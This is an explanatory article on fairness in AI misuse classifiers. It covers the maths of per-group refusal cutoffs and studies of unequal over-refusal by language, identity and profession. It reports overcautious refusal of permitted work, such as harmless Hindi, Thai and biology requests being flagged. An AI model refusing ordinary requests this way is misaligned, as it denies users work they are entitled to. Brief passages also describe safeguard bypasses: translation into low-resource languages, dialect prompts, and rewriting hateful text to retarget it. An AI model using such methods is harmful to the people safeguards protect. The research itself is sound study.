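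Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, derive the correct rule for two groups, but their example violates it. In our terms, the two groups are equally large, and in both, harmless scores average 0 and harmful scores average 4. The standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. With a 10% budget, they call a shared cutoff of 2.56 the optimum. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff should be the same in both groups, but at 2.56 it is 9.4 in the first and 1.3 in the second. The ratios are equal at a shared cutoff only if that cutoff is 2. Their formula gives cutoffs of about 2.08 and 2.73, which reduce the share of missed cases from 19.5% to 18.2%.

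Even with these better cutoffs, the false-positive rate is 1.9% in the first group and 18.1% in the second. So the most effective rule can leave refusals very unequal, and whether that gap can be reduced depends on its cause.

### Harmless requests from one group score too high

A classifier may score one group's requests too high. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in models that detect abusive comments, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Such models had learned to associate the names of often-attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with abuse. One cutoff can still work for everyone if the shift in scores is small and the classifier otherwise separates the classes perfectly. When the shift is large, harmless comments about one group score higher than abusive comments about others, so no single cutoff works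 for all groups.

A score shift that is the same for harmless and harmful requests is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose B's harmful scores in our example averaged 3.5 instead of 3, so that all of B's scores were half a point too high. Raising B's cutoff by half a point would cancel the shift exactly. Both groups would then have a 1% false-positive rate, and overall detection would rise from 73.7% under a shared cutoff to 75.0%. Requiring equal refusal would not reduce detection, since the best cutoffs already produce it.

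Scores can also be too low. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open language models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of training text, such as English, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. To test whether this was because the models couldn't recognise harm in the second group, Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness score from the models' internal activations, using only the languages with plenty of training text.

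The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful prompts in those languages scored lower on average. A cutoff set on the well-resourced languages could be badly wrong for the others, and resetting it with one or two labelled prompts of each kind often improved the results. This suggests that an operator can sometimes correct a large gap between languages without retraining. However, the models were small, and the researchers chose each cutoff for a high F1 score, not for a strict false-positive limit.

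### The classifier separates harm less well in one group

In the worked example, B's harmless scores are half a point higher than A's but its harmful scores are the same, so B's harmless and harmful scores are 2.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3. To distinguish this from a pure shift, in which both sets of scores move by the same amount, Borkan and colleagues suggest computing the area under the ROC curve within each group. The area is 0.983 for A and 0.961 for B, whereas a pure shift would have left B's at 0.983.

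Weaker separation has a surprising effect on the best cutoffs. Suppose B's harmless scores averaged 2, only one standard deviation below its harmful ones:

| | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Detection in A | Detection in B | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff | 0.05% | 9.6% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Best cutoffs | 1.09% | 0.20% | 76% | 3% | 69% |

Under the shared cutoff, refusals of B's harmless requests use nearly the whole false-positive budget. The best cutoffs refuse almost none of B's requests, because refusals in that group catch so little misuse. Overall detection nearly doubles, and B, which was refused far more often than A, is now refused less often. Anyone who looked only at false-positive rates would conclude that the classifier treats B well.

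Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found this pattern in practice. They tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. The language on which a system performed worst could look the most fairly treated if one counted only false positives.

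Better modelling can fix part of this. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the difference between two groups' error rates into three components:

- Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. It tends to be larger for a group with few examples, and collecting more of them reduces it.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit the group's data. A more flexible model reduces it.
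- Noise is error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. Only new kinds of information reduce it.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, a model can equalise their error rates without new information only by doing worse than the best possible model in at least one group. They therefore recommend looking for better data before imposing a fairness constraint.

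Sabadin and colleagues illustrate noise in moderation with the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. The words are identical, so no amount of training on single messages will separate the two cases. The system would have to know who sent the message or what came before it. The same problem arises when a pharmacologist and a poisoner ask the same question about a toxin.

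### Prevalence differs between groups

Suppose the classifier works equally well in groups A and B, with harmless scores averaging 0 and harmful scores averaging 3, but B sends 10% of the harmless requests and 30% of the harmful ones. A shared cutoff of 2.326 refuses 1% of harmless requests in each group and detects 75.0% of misuse. The optimal cutoffs are 1.948 for B and 2.398 for A, which refuse 2.57% of B's harmless requests and 0.83% of A's, and raise detection to 76.5%.

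An honest member of B is then three times as likely to be refused as an honest member of A, only because other members of B misuse the system more. More data and a more flexible model would not remove this gap, since the probabilities behind it are correct. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that groups facing the same cutoff on risk can still have very different false-positive rates if their prevalence differs or if the score separates positives from negatives better in one group. New information about individual requests can still narrow the gap, because the sender's group matters less when the request itself shows more clearly whether it is harmful.

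An operator should check that a difference in prevalence is real before acting on it. If a group's requests are more often harmful in the training set than in actual traffic, the classifier may overestimate misuse by that group and score its harmless requests too high. Better data or recalibration can correct this.

A true difference between groups may also not last, because misusers can sometimes choose their group. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training text raised the rate at which they got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In the main example, the best cutoffs detect 75% of misuse in A and 60% in B, so misusers have a reason to move to B if they can. If enough of them moved to raise B's share of harmful requests from 10% to 50%, the new best cutoffs would raise B's false-positive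 rate from 1.21% to 5.1%, and B's honest users would be refused about four times as often.

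## Measured differences in over-refusal between groups

The cutoffs in the previous section rested on scores we made up. Several research teams have measured how unevenly real systems refuse people, usually by sending similar requests on behalf of different groups and counting the refusals. Their results are hard to compare because "group" can mean three things:

- who the user is, such as a teenager, a Black American or a chemist
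- which language or dialect the user writes in
- whom the request is about, as in a request for a joke about Mexicans

An equal-refusal constraint protects users, so evidence about who is asking, and in what language, is directly relevant to it. A system's refusal to write jokes about Mexicans is weak evidence of how it treats Mexican users, because anyone can ask for such a joke.

Even between groups of users, a gap can arise in two ways. Sort harmless requests into types t, such as cooking, chemistry or politics. Let w_gt be the share of group g's harmless requests that belong to type t, and f_gt the false-positive rate on those requests. The group's overall false-positive rate is

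f_g = Σ_t w_gt f_gt.

Chemists may have a higher over-refusal rate than cooks because they ask about chemistry more often (a difference in w) or because the classifier flags the same question more often when a chemist sends it (a difference in f). An experiment that changes the user's stated identity but keeps the request fixed measures only the difference in f. The equal-refusal constraint applies to each group's total rate, which also depends on what the group asks.

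### Users who say who they are

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open language models about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the user began with a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others there was no profile, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The experiment tested the models' own trained refusals, without a separate misuse classifier. One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, refused nothing, so the results describe only the other, Gemma-3-12B:

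| Version | Refusal rate | Requests for clarification | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 28.9% | 630 | 7 |
| White profile | 20.7% | 440 | 15 |
| Singaporean profile | 18.8% | 408 | 6 |
| African American English, no profile | 5.4% | 116 | 3 |
| Singaporean English, no profile | 0.8% | 16 | 2 |
| Standard English, no profile | 4.5% | 95 | 5 |

The three profiles differ by a single word, so the 8-point gap between the Black and White profiles is good evidence that the model responds to stated race. But 98% of the responses Haq and Saldías count as refusals are requests for clarification, such as asking for the full prompt. That request is reasonable when the prompt is a fragment like "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion".

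Haq and Saldías reply that real confusion would not vary with the user's race, and that having to explain oneself again is also a burden. Both points are fair. Still, a misuse classifier's flags correspond to outright refusals, and only 38 of the 13,206 responses were outright refusals. The White profile received 15 and the Black profile 7, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

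Haq and Saldías also found 706 prompts, almost a third of the total, that Gemma answered in some versions and refused in others. This count mixes several effects because it covers all six versions, includes the clarification requests and uses only one response per prompt and version. If a model's answers varied with any small change in wording, many prompts would show this pattern even if race had no effect.

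The results on dialect are weaker than Haq and Saldías suggest when they describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect reduces refusals to near zero. When prompts included no profile, Gemma refused African American English slightly more often than standard English (5.4% against 4.5%) and Singaporean English less often (0.8%). Most of the drop comes from removing the profile, since even the White profile raised refusals from 4.5% to 20.7%. The researchers also wrote only one instruction for each dialect, so the results may not hold for real speakers.

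People rarely state their race before asking a question, but Haq and Saldías point out that a chatbot with memory may carry such a detail into every later conversation. The detail could also reach misuse classifiers that read stored memory, as Anthropic's do on Fable 5.

An experiment on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, found larger effects. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, opened each conversation with a short biography written by ChatGPT, then asked for a political argument or restricted information. They sent more than 225,000 requests. The model refused conservative-leaning requests 76% of the time from liberal personas and 44% of the time from conservative ones. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the time from conservative personas and 40% of the time from liberal ones. It also tended to treat American football fans as more conservative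 if their team had a conservative following.

GPT-3.5 also refused restricted information more often to women than to men, and more often to Asian-American personas than to those of other ethnic groups. These findings are less certain because, when Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, although refusals of political requests did not. Each identity had five biographies, so other details in them could explain part of the gap between women and men.

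These are not false-positive rates either, because some of the restricted information was illegal or dangerous and refusing it may have been right. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that the model had refused for some personas and answered for others. Such borderline requests are best for detecting an effect of identity, but they exaggerate its size in ordinary traffic, where most requests are not borderline.

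### Languages

The largest measured gaps are between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two open classifiers from the company Astroware AI, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, which score requests before a language model answers them. Astroware published the share of harmless requests that they flag and the share of harmful requests that they miss:

| Languages | False positives, 0.8B | Missed, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Missed, 4B |
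|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The Indic, Southeast Asian and Arabic-script rows probably describe one language each (Hindi, Thai and Arabic). Those are the only languages from these groups in PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language collection made largely by translating English requests, on which Astroware also tested the classifiers. The rows appear to come from that collection, because weighting each row by its number of languages there gives average false-positive rates of 23.9% for the small classifier and 19.2% for the large one, which match the averages Astroware published.

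On that reading, the small classifier flags about two thirds of harmless requests in Hindi and Thai, three times the English rate. It also misses far more harmful requests in those languages. It must therefore separate harmful from harmless requests less well in Hindi than in English, because uniformly higher scores alone would make it miss fewer harmful requests in Hindi. Raising the Hindi cutoff would reduce the number of harmless requests flagged, but the classifier would then miss even more harmful ones.

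Astroware's explanation does not fit its own data. It says that harmful examples made up the smallest share of the training data in these two language groups, at 28.7% for Indic and 30.1% for Southeast Asian languages, against 45.4% for English. But the share was lower still for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), European languages (26.7%) and Arabic-script languages (27.7%), whose false-positive rates are close to or below the English rate. Astroware also mentions that it lost more harmful examples in the weak languages because translation models refused to translate them, and this remains a possible cause.

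At first, Astroware translated only harmful requests, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Astroware then added harmless translations in every language. In the released version, the small classifier's false-positive rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is within half a point of its rate for English.

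### How the choice of test requests changes the gap

*HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that its false-positive rates are well above the English rate in every other language group. The English rate it uses is 4.3%, the small classifier's average over seven English-language benchmarks. On the multilingual test, however, the same classifier flags 22.1% of harmless English requests. Its false-positive rate for European languages is almost four times the 4.3% figure but lower than 22.1%. Its rates for Hindi and Thai are higher than both English figures.

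The English rate differs fivefold between the two tests because they use different requests; the classifier and the language are the same. In the formula above, the tests have different weights w, and a test with more borderline requests gives a higher rate for any group.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found even larger swings. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that score text for hate speech and other abuse. They used four datasets: ToxiGen, which has many machine-written statements with implied hate; Civil Comments, a set of longer comments; HateXplain, a set of short texts with explicit language; and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which concentrates on stereotypes. The services flagged these shares of the harmless texts:

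| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

If a researcher compared one group's texts from ToxiGen with another group's from HateXplain, Perspective would appear to have a bias of 41 percentage points. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a milder version of this error can occur within a single dataset. If one group's texts include more edge cases, its error rates will be higher even when the service treats all groups alike.

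Their remedy is to write neutral sentences and swap only the word that names the group, so any change in the score must come from that word. This is the right test for whether a classifier reacts to identity itself, but it misses other differences in how groups write. For example, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services wrongly flag reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Neutral sentences would never contain these slurs, so the test could show no gap for a group even if the classifier flags its members' harmless messages every day.

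Translation has a similar limitation: it keeps the content fixed but may produce requests that no native speaker would write. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using language models to write requests directly in each of 13 languages and regional varieties, based on safety rules from AI regulations and official guidance in those languages. The requests are either plain or refined. In plain requests, users state their purpose openly. In refined ones, harmless users mention dangerous things for a legitimate reason and write like a professional or an official.

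Zhao and colleagues meant the refined requests to be harder, but not every classifier found them so:

| Classifier | False positives, plain requests | False positives, refined requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 27% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 22% | 2% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 6% | 19% |

BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, would therefore rank as the least prone to over-refusal of the three on a test of only plain requests, and as the most prone on a test of only refined ones. If users in one country write more formally than users in another, the same classifier could favour either country.

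BabelSafe does not report false-positive or miss rates for each language. It gives only F1, which combines precision and detection rate, and only for BabelGuard-7B. On refined requests, F1 ranges only from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, but even groups with equal F1 scores can have very different rates of refused harmless requests. On a test with as many harmful as harmless requests, a classifier that detects 97% of misuse and flags 19% of harmless requests has an F1 of 0.90, as does one that detects 83% and flags 2%.

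Per-language rates from BabelSafe would also be hard to interpret, because the languages have different rules. The Chinese sources yielded 157 safety rules and the Turkish ones 10, so a gap between the two languages might reflect which topics the regulators covered. The labels, which came from a panel of five language models, are also uncertain. Individual native speakers agreed with them on 83% of refined requests, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

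Errors by an AI judge can distort a comparison more if they are concentrated in one language. While building HaloGuard, Astroware used a language model to check that translated requests had kept their harmful intent. In a pilot on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. Astroware switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. If it had used the same model to build or label a test, the Amharic results would mostly have reflected how poorly the model understood Amharic.

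### Requests about a group

Some of the best-known evidence of unequal refusal concerns the people mentioned in a request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted hateful requests from the WildGuardMix dataset into 800 templates with a blank for the target. They filled the blank with each of 41 groups, making 32,800 prompts, and sent these to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, again testing the models' own refusals.

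On average across the models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least common when the target was American, Canadian, French, Taoist, a man or a woman. The pattern held in most models, though GPT-4o's refusals did not differ significantly by gender.

All of these prompts were harmful, so refusing was always the right response. The models protected Mexicans better than they protected the French, but reading the refusal rates as over-refusal would suggest that the models mistreat Mexicans. Khorramrouz and Levy measured differences in detection and did not measure false positives.

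Uneven detection can also endanger the groups that a model protects well. Khorramrouz and Levy took hateful texts that Llama had written about one group and asked it to rewrite them about another group, for which it had refused the original request. Human annotators judged that the rewrites succeeded in about 90% of 500 attempts, although they sometimes disagreed about whether the new text was as harmful as the original.

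The audit by Hartmann and colleagues includes harmless texts about groups. One set had 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On a mix of these and other texts, the area under its ROC curve was 0.49, no better than guessing, so a different cutoff would not have helped. Amazon's and OpenAI's services reached 0.77 and 0.86 on the same kind of mix, which suggests that the texts were possible to classify.

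Failures like this one can still lead to unequal refusal of users, because people often ask about groups they belong to. A Jewish teacher preparing a lesson on antisemitism would be wrongly refused far more often than most other users, even if the classifier had no information about who was asking. The operator would see the gap only by counting false positives by user, because a test that swaps the user's stated identity would not reveal it.

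### Professions

Over-refusal rates probably differ more between professions than between most other groups of users, but the evidence is less direct. Developers report how their classifiers affect requests about subjects such as biology and hacking, but not how often they refuse biologists or security researchers.

In 2024 Anthropic used Clio, its tool for sorting conversations by topic while protecting privacy, to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers. It found that they wrongly flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security. The effects on biology have been larger. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and the retrained classifier later cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

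A hypothetical example shows what such a cut could mean for users. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmless biology questions and 0.05% of other harmless requests, whoever sends them. Half of a biologist's harmless requests are about biology, and one in a thousand of a historian's. The classifier is then improved so that it flags 85% fewer of the harmless biology questions:

| | Biologist's false-positive rate | Historian's false-positive rate | Ratio |
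|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.5% | 0.14% | 328 |
| After | 7.2% | 0.06% | 111 |

The biologist benefits greatly but is still refused over a hundred times as often as the historian. This gap comes entirely from the weights w, because the classifier treats the same question the same way whichever of them asks it. Replacing "I am a biologist" with "I am a historian" in a prompt would not change the result.

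Even if Anthropic published its numbers by profession, they would not show how large the real gap is. The 85% figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones. Anthropic also doesn't count intended blocks as false positives, so a biologist who could get almost no answers at launch might have had a false-positive rate close to zero. A fair comparison between professions would need to report deliberate blocks of legitimate work separately from mistakes.

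No developer appears to publish production false-positive rates by language, profession or any other user group. Astroware's figures by language come from a test collection, and Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, measured on live traffic, covers all users together. Language would be the easiest grouping to start with, because a developer can identify it from the request without asking users for personal information.

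## How an equal-refusal constraint moves the cutoffs and what it costs

Suppose an operator finds that its classifier flags harmless Hindi requests three times as often as harmless English ones. It wants to equalise the two rates without exceeding its overall false-positive budget α. The basic Neyman-Pearson lemma handles only one constraint, but a more general version gives the best cutoffs under both. We assume for now that the operator knows every sender's group and that misusers don't change groups in response to the cutoffs.

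### The lemma with several limits

Let a(x) be what flagging request x adds to the operator's goal. Flagging x also uses up some of m limited quantities. Write u₁(x), …, u_m(x) for the amounts it uses and U₁, …, U_m for the totals available. Suppose a rule uses exactly these totals and there are constants k₁, …, k_m such that it flags every request with

a(x) > k₁u₁(x) + … + k_m u_m(x)

and no request for which the left side is smaller than the right. Then no other rule that uses the same totals achieves more. If none of the constants is negative, no rule that uses less achieves more either. Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, give both results.

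Each request has a net value, which is a(x) minus the amount it uses of each constrained quantity multiplied by that quantity's constant. The rule flags every request with a positive net value and none with a negative one, so no rival rule can have a higher total net value. A rival that uses the same totals has the same amount subtracted, so it can't achieve more of the goal. If no constant is negative, the same is true of a rival that uses less, because it has no more subtracted.

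Neyman and Pearson's original lemma allowed for several constraints, but they showed only that a rule of this form is best if it exists. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, proved that a best rule exists whenever any rule satisfies the constraints and that, under a mild condition, every best rule has this form. An operator can therefore consider only rules of this form without missing a better one.

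### One quantile for each group

The overall false-positive rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of harmless requests. If all groups have the same rate and the overall rate is α, every group's rate must be α, which is the same as giving each group its own budget of α.

Flagging request x from group g adds h_g p₁g(x) to overall detection. It uses p₀g(x) of group g's budget and none of any other group's. By the lemma, the operator should flag the request when

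h_g p₁g(x) > k_g p₀g(x), or equivalently L_g(x) > k_g/h_g.

Each group has its own constant k_g, which the operator sets so that the group's false-positive rate is α. If the score rises with the likelihood ratio within each group, this is a cutoff on the score:

c_g = the 1−α quantile of the scores of group g's harmless requests.

With a budget of 1%, each group's cutoff is the 99th percentile of its own scores on harmless requests. A system can apply these cutoffs by converting each raw score to a percentile among the harmless requests from the sender's group, then flagging requests above the 99th. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, describe a similar conversion that other researchers proposed for a different goal, flagging the same share of all people in each group.

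A group's equal-refusal cutoff does not depend on its share of misuse h_g or its size. If misuse by one group rises tenfold, its cutoff stays the same, whereas the best cutoffs without the constraint would shift more of the false-positive budget to that group. The constraint therefore keeps honest users from being refused more often because others in their group misuse the system more. However, it can also reduce the amount of misuse caught within the same budget.

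An operator might prefer to cap every group's false-positive rate at α without requiring the rates to be equal. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) raises this option for monitors of AI agents and points out that a limit on the overall false-alarm rate doesn't limit the rate in the worst-off group. Such caps lead to the same cutoffs as requiring equal rates. Detection in a group never falls as its false-positive rate rises, so the operator should use each group's whole allowance, which puts every rate at α. The lemma confirms this because none of the constants k_g is negative.

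The two policies can differ when scores are tied. If the operator won't randomise and the nearest available rates are 0.7% in one group and 0.9% in another, both rates satisfy a 1% cap but they aren't equal. A cap also extends easily to different budgets α_g for different groups, a possibility Gao mentions.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same form of rule by another route, for algorithms that advise judges on which defendants to detain before trial. Any rule that has equal false-positive rates but doesn't use cutoffs must detain some lower-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones from the same group. Detaining the higher-risk defendants instead, while keeping the number of wrongly detained people fixed, lets the court detain more people who would have committed a violent crime. This swap leaves every group's false-positive rate unchanged, so the argument also holds when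 the rates may differ by a set tolerance.

Under a review budget, the common rate isn't α. The operator looks for the rate f at which total flags fill the reviewers' capacity ρ:

(1 − π)f + π Σ h_g R_g(f) = ρ.

The left side rises with f, so the equation has only one solution. Each group's cutoff is then the 1−f quantile of its harmless scores. In this case, a rise in misuse moves all the cutoffs together.

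### Allowing a tolerance

Exact equality is stricter than most operators need. Suppose there are two groups, and without the constraint the best rule refuses B more often than A. The operator will accept a gap of up to ε between their rates. Any pair of rates that uses the whole budget can be written in terms of the gap t = f_B − f_A:

f_B = α + b_A t and f_A = α − b_B t.

Subtracting the second from the first gives t, and their weighted average is α. Moving along this line, overall detection rises until the gap reaches its unconstrained size t*, then falls, because both groups' ROC curves are concave. If t* is at most ε, the operator should change nothing. If t* is larger, it should stop at the edge of the tolerance:

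f_B = α + b_A ε and f_A = α − b_B ε.

Each group's cutoff is again a quantile of its own harmless scores, now at 1−f_B for B and 1−f_A for A. For example, B might send a tenth of harmless requests, with an overall false-positive budget of 1% and a tolerance of one percentage point between the groups' rates. The false-positive rates are then 1.9% for B and 0.9% for A, so B's rate is nine times as far from the 1% average as A's.

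With more than two groups, the operator chooses a band of refusal rates with width ε. Groups whose preferred rates fall inside the band keep those rates, and the others move to the nearest edge. The operator then adjusts μ and the band's position to use the budget and catch the most misuse.

The lemma also gives the price of the tolerance. Treat the gap as a second limited quantity, which flags on B's harmless requests use up and flags on A's replenish. With k as the price of the budget and λ as the price of the gap, the operator flags a request when L_g(x)·h_g/b_g exceeds

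- k + λ/b_B for a sender in B
- k − λ/b_A for a sender in A

Without the constraint, λ is zero and both groups face the same cutoff on the probability of harm. The constraint makes B's cutoff higher than A's, so B's requests must look more dangerous before the classifier flags them. The adjustment is inversely proportional to group size, so the smaller group's cutoff moves more. The constant λ is also the rate at which overall detection rises as the operator relaxes ε.

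Zeng and colleagues derive group cutoffs of this kind for an operator that minimises errors instead of working within a false-positive budget. They also prove that the loss in accuracy from narrowing the gap is convex, so each further cut of the same size adds at least as many errors as the last. With a fixed budget, the loss in detection rate is also convex. If the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between two rules, its false-positive rate, gap and detection rate are the averages of the two rules' values. The best rule for a gap tolerance halfway between theirs must therefore detect at least as much misuse as the coin toss does.

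### When equality costs nothing

Without the constraint, the best division satisfies h_g R_g′(f_g) = μb_g in every group. Equal refusal is therefore free exactly when

h_g R_g′(α)/b_g is the same for every group.

This holds, for example, when the groups have the same ROC curve and the same prevalence of misuse. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such coinciding curves "matching". The groups' raw scores can still differ by a constant shift, but group-specific cutoffs cancel it, so the groups have equal false-positive rates and equal detection rates.

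If the groups' ROC curves differ, equal refusal rates leave detection rates unequal. To equalise both, an operator would have to choose a point that every group can reach. Hardt and colleagues show that this limits all groups to the lowest of the curves, and may require randomising some decisions to bring the better-classified groups down to it. Equalising false-positive rates alone does not require moving any group to a lower curve.

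The condition can also hold by coincidence. In the running example, harmless scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, harmful scores average 3 in both, and all have a standard deviation of 1. At a 1% budget, the ROC curves have slopes of 11.9 for A and 14.7 for B. If misuse were equally prevalent in both groups, equal refusal rates would catch less misuse because these slopes differ. If B sent 8.2% of the misuse instead of 10%, its lower prevalence would exactly offset its steeper slope.

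The budget also affects which group the best rule refuses more often. With equal prevalence, the two slopes are equal at α = 0.30%. The best rule refuses B more often than A at larger budgets and less often at smaller ones. At α = 0.05%, close to the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its newer system, the best rates are 0.052% for A and 0.035% for B. Requiring equal rates at that budget would therefore raise refusals for B, the group with the worse classifier.

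Corbett-Davies and colleagues think an exact coincidence is unlikely in practice. In their simulation, the groups had equal prevalence, but a single risk cutoff still produced unequal false-positive rates because one group had more people at the extremes.

### Why closing a small gap costs little

Let f_g* be group g's false-positive rate under the best rule without the constraint. Equality moves each rate from f_g* to α. Expanding the ROC curves around f_g* gives the change in overall detection:

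Σ h_g R_g′(f_g*)(α − f_g*) + ½ Σ h_g R_g″(f_g*)(α − f_g*)² + …

At the best division, h_g R_g′(f_g*) equals μb_g, so the first sum is μ Σ b_g(α − f_g*). This is zero, because both sets of rates use the same total budget. The curves are concave, so their second derivatives are negative or zero, and the loss is approximately

½ Σ h_g |R_g″(f_g*)| (f_g* − α)².

Near the best division of the false-positive budget, a little budget catches almost as much misuse in one group as in the other, so moving it between them hardly changes the total caught. The loss grows with the square of the amount moved, so halving a small gap in refusal rates cuts the loss from closing it by about three quarters. If the gap is small, a tolerance of half its size also avoids about three quarters of the loss.

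We can now complete the running example with equal prevalence, where B sends 10% of the harmless requests and 10% of the harmful ones:

| Rule | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Detection in A | Detection in B | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff | 2.409 | 2.409 | 0.80% | 2.81% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.26% |
| Exact equality | 2.326 | 2.826 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 75.0% | 56.9% | 73.17% |
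| Best cutoffs | 2.335 | 2.752 | 0.98% | 1.21% | 74.7% | 59.8% | 73.19% |

Requiring exactly equal refusal rates lowers detection by 0.029 percentage points compared with the best cutoffs (the approximation gives 0.026). The operator could recover this loss by raising the false-positive budget from 1% to about 1.002%. Allowing refusal rates to differ by up to one point would leave the best cutoffs unchanged, because they produce a gap of only 0.24 points.

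Detection is 0.9 points higher with equal refusal rates than with the shared cutoff, which used too much of the false-positive budget on group B. An operator that currently uses one cutoff for everyone would therefore catch more misuse by equalising refusals. An equal-refusal constraint can never raise detection above that of the best rule, but few operators start from that rule.

### When one group sends much of the misuse

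Now suppose B still sends 10% of the harmless requests but half of the harmful ones. Nothing else changes, including the ROC curves.

| Rule | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Detection in A | Detection in B | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cutoffs | 2.550 | 2.131 | 0.54% | 5.15% | 67.4% | 80.8% | 74.1% |
| Shared cutoff | 2.409 | 2.409 | 0.80% | 2.81% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
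| One-point tolerance | 2.366 | 2.575 | 0.90% | 1.90% | 73.7% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Exact equality | 2.326 | 2.826 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 75.0% | 56.9% | 65.9% |

Requiring exactly equal refusal rates now lowers the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier catches 659 instead of 741. It catches 38 more in group A but 119 fewer in group B.

If 1 in 10,000 requests overall is harmful, the best rule flags any request with at least a 0.13% chance of being harmful, whoever sent it. If refusal rates must be exactly equal across groups, the classifier refuses requests from A with as little as a 0.07% chance of harm but allows requests from B with up to a 0.73% chance. The most suspicious requests it allows from B are 11 times as likely to be harmful as the least suspicious ones it refuses from A.

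Both tables have the same equal-refusal cutoffs and the same detection rates within each group. They differ only in each group's share of harmful requests. With equal refusal rates, detection is lower in B than in A, so overall detection falls as B's share rises. It drops below the shared cutoff's 72.3% once B sends more than about 15% of harmful requests, which corresponds to odds of misuse about 1.6 times as high in B as in A.

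The shared cutoff leaves a gap of 2.0 points between the groups' false-positive rates, and no other rule with the same budget and a gap of at most 2.0 points catches more misuse. With two groups, the budget and the gap together determine both false-positive rates. In the equal-prevalence case, the shared cutoff is not optimal at any tolerance, because the best rule there has both a smaller gap and higher detection.

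Detection falls faster as the allowed gap in refusal rates between groups approaches zero. Increasing the allowed gap from zero to 1 point raises detection by 4.2 points, and increasing it to 2 points adds about 2.2 more. Another 2.6 points, which reaches the unconstrained gap, adds only 1.8. At exact equality, detection rises at a rate λ of 6.0 points per point of allowed gap, so allowing a gap of just 0.1 points would recover about 0.6 points of detection. An operator that cares about equality but can't accept the full loss of detection should therefore consider allowing a small gap before it gives up on the constraint.

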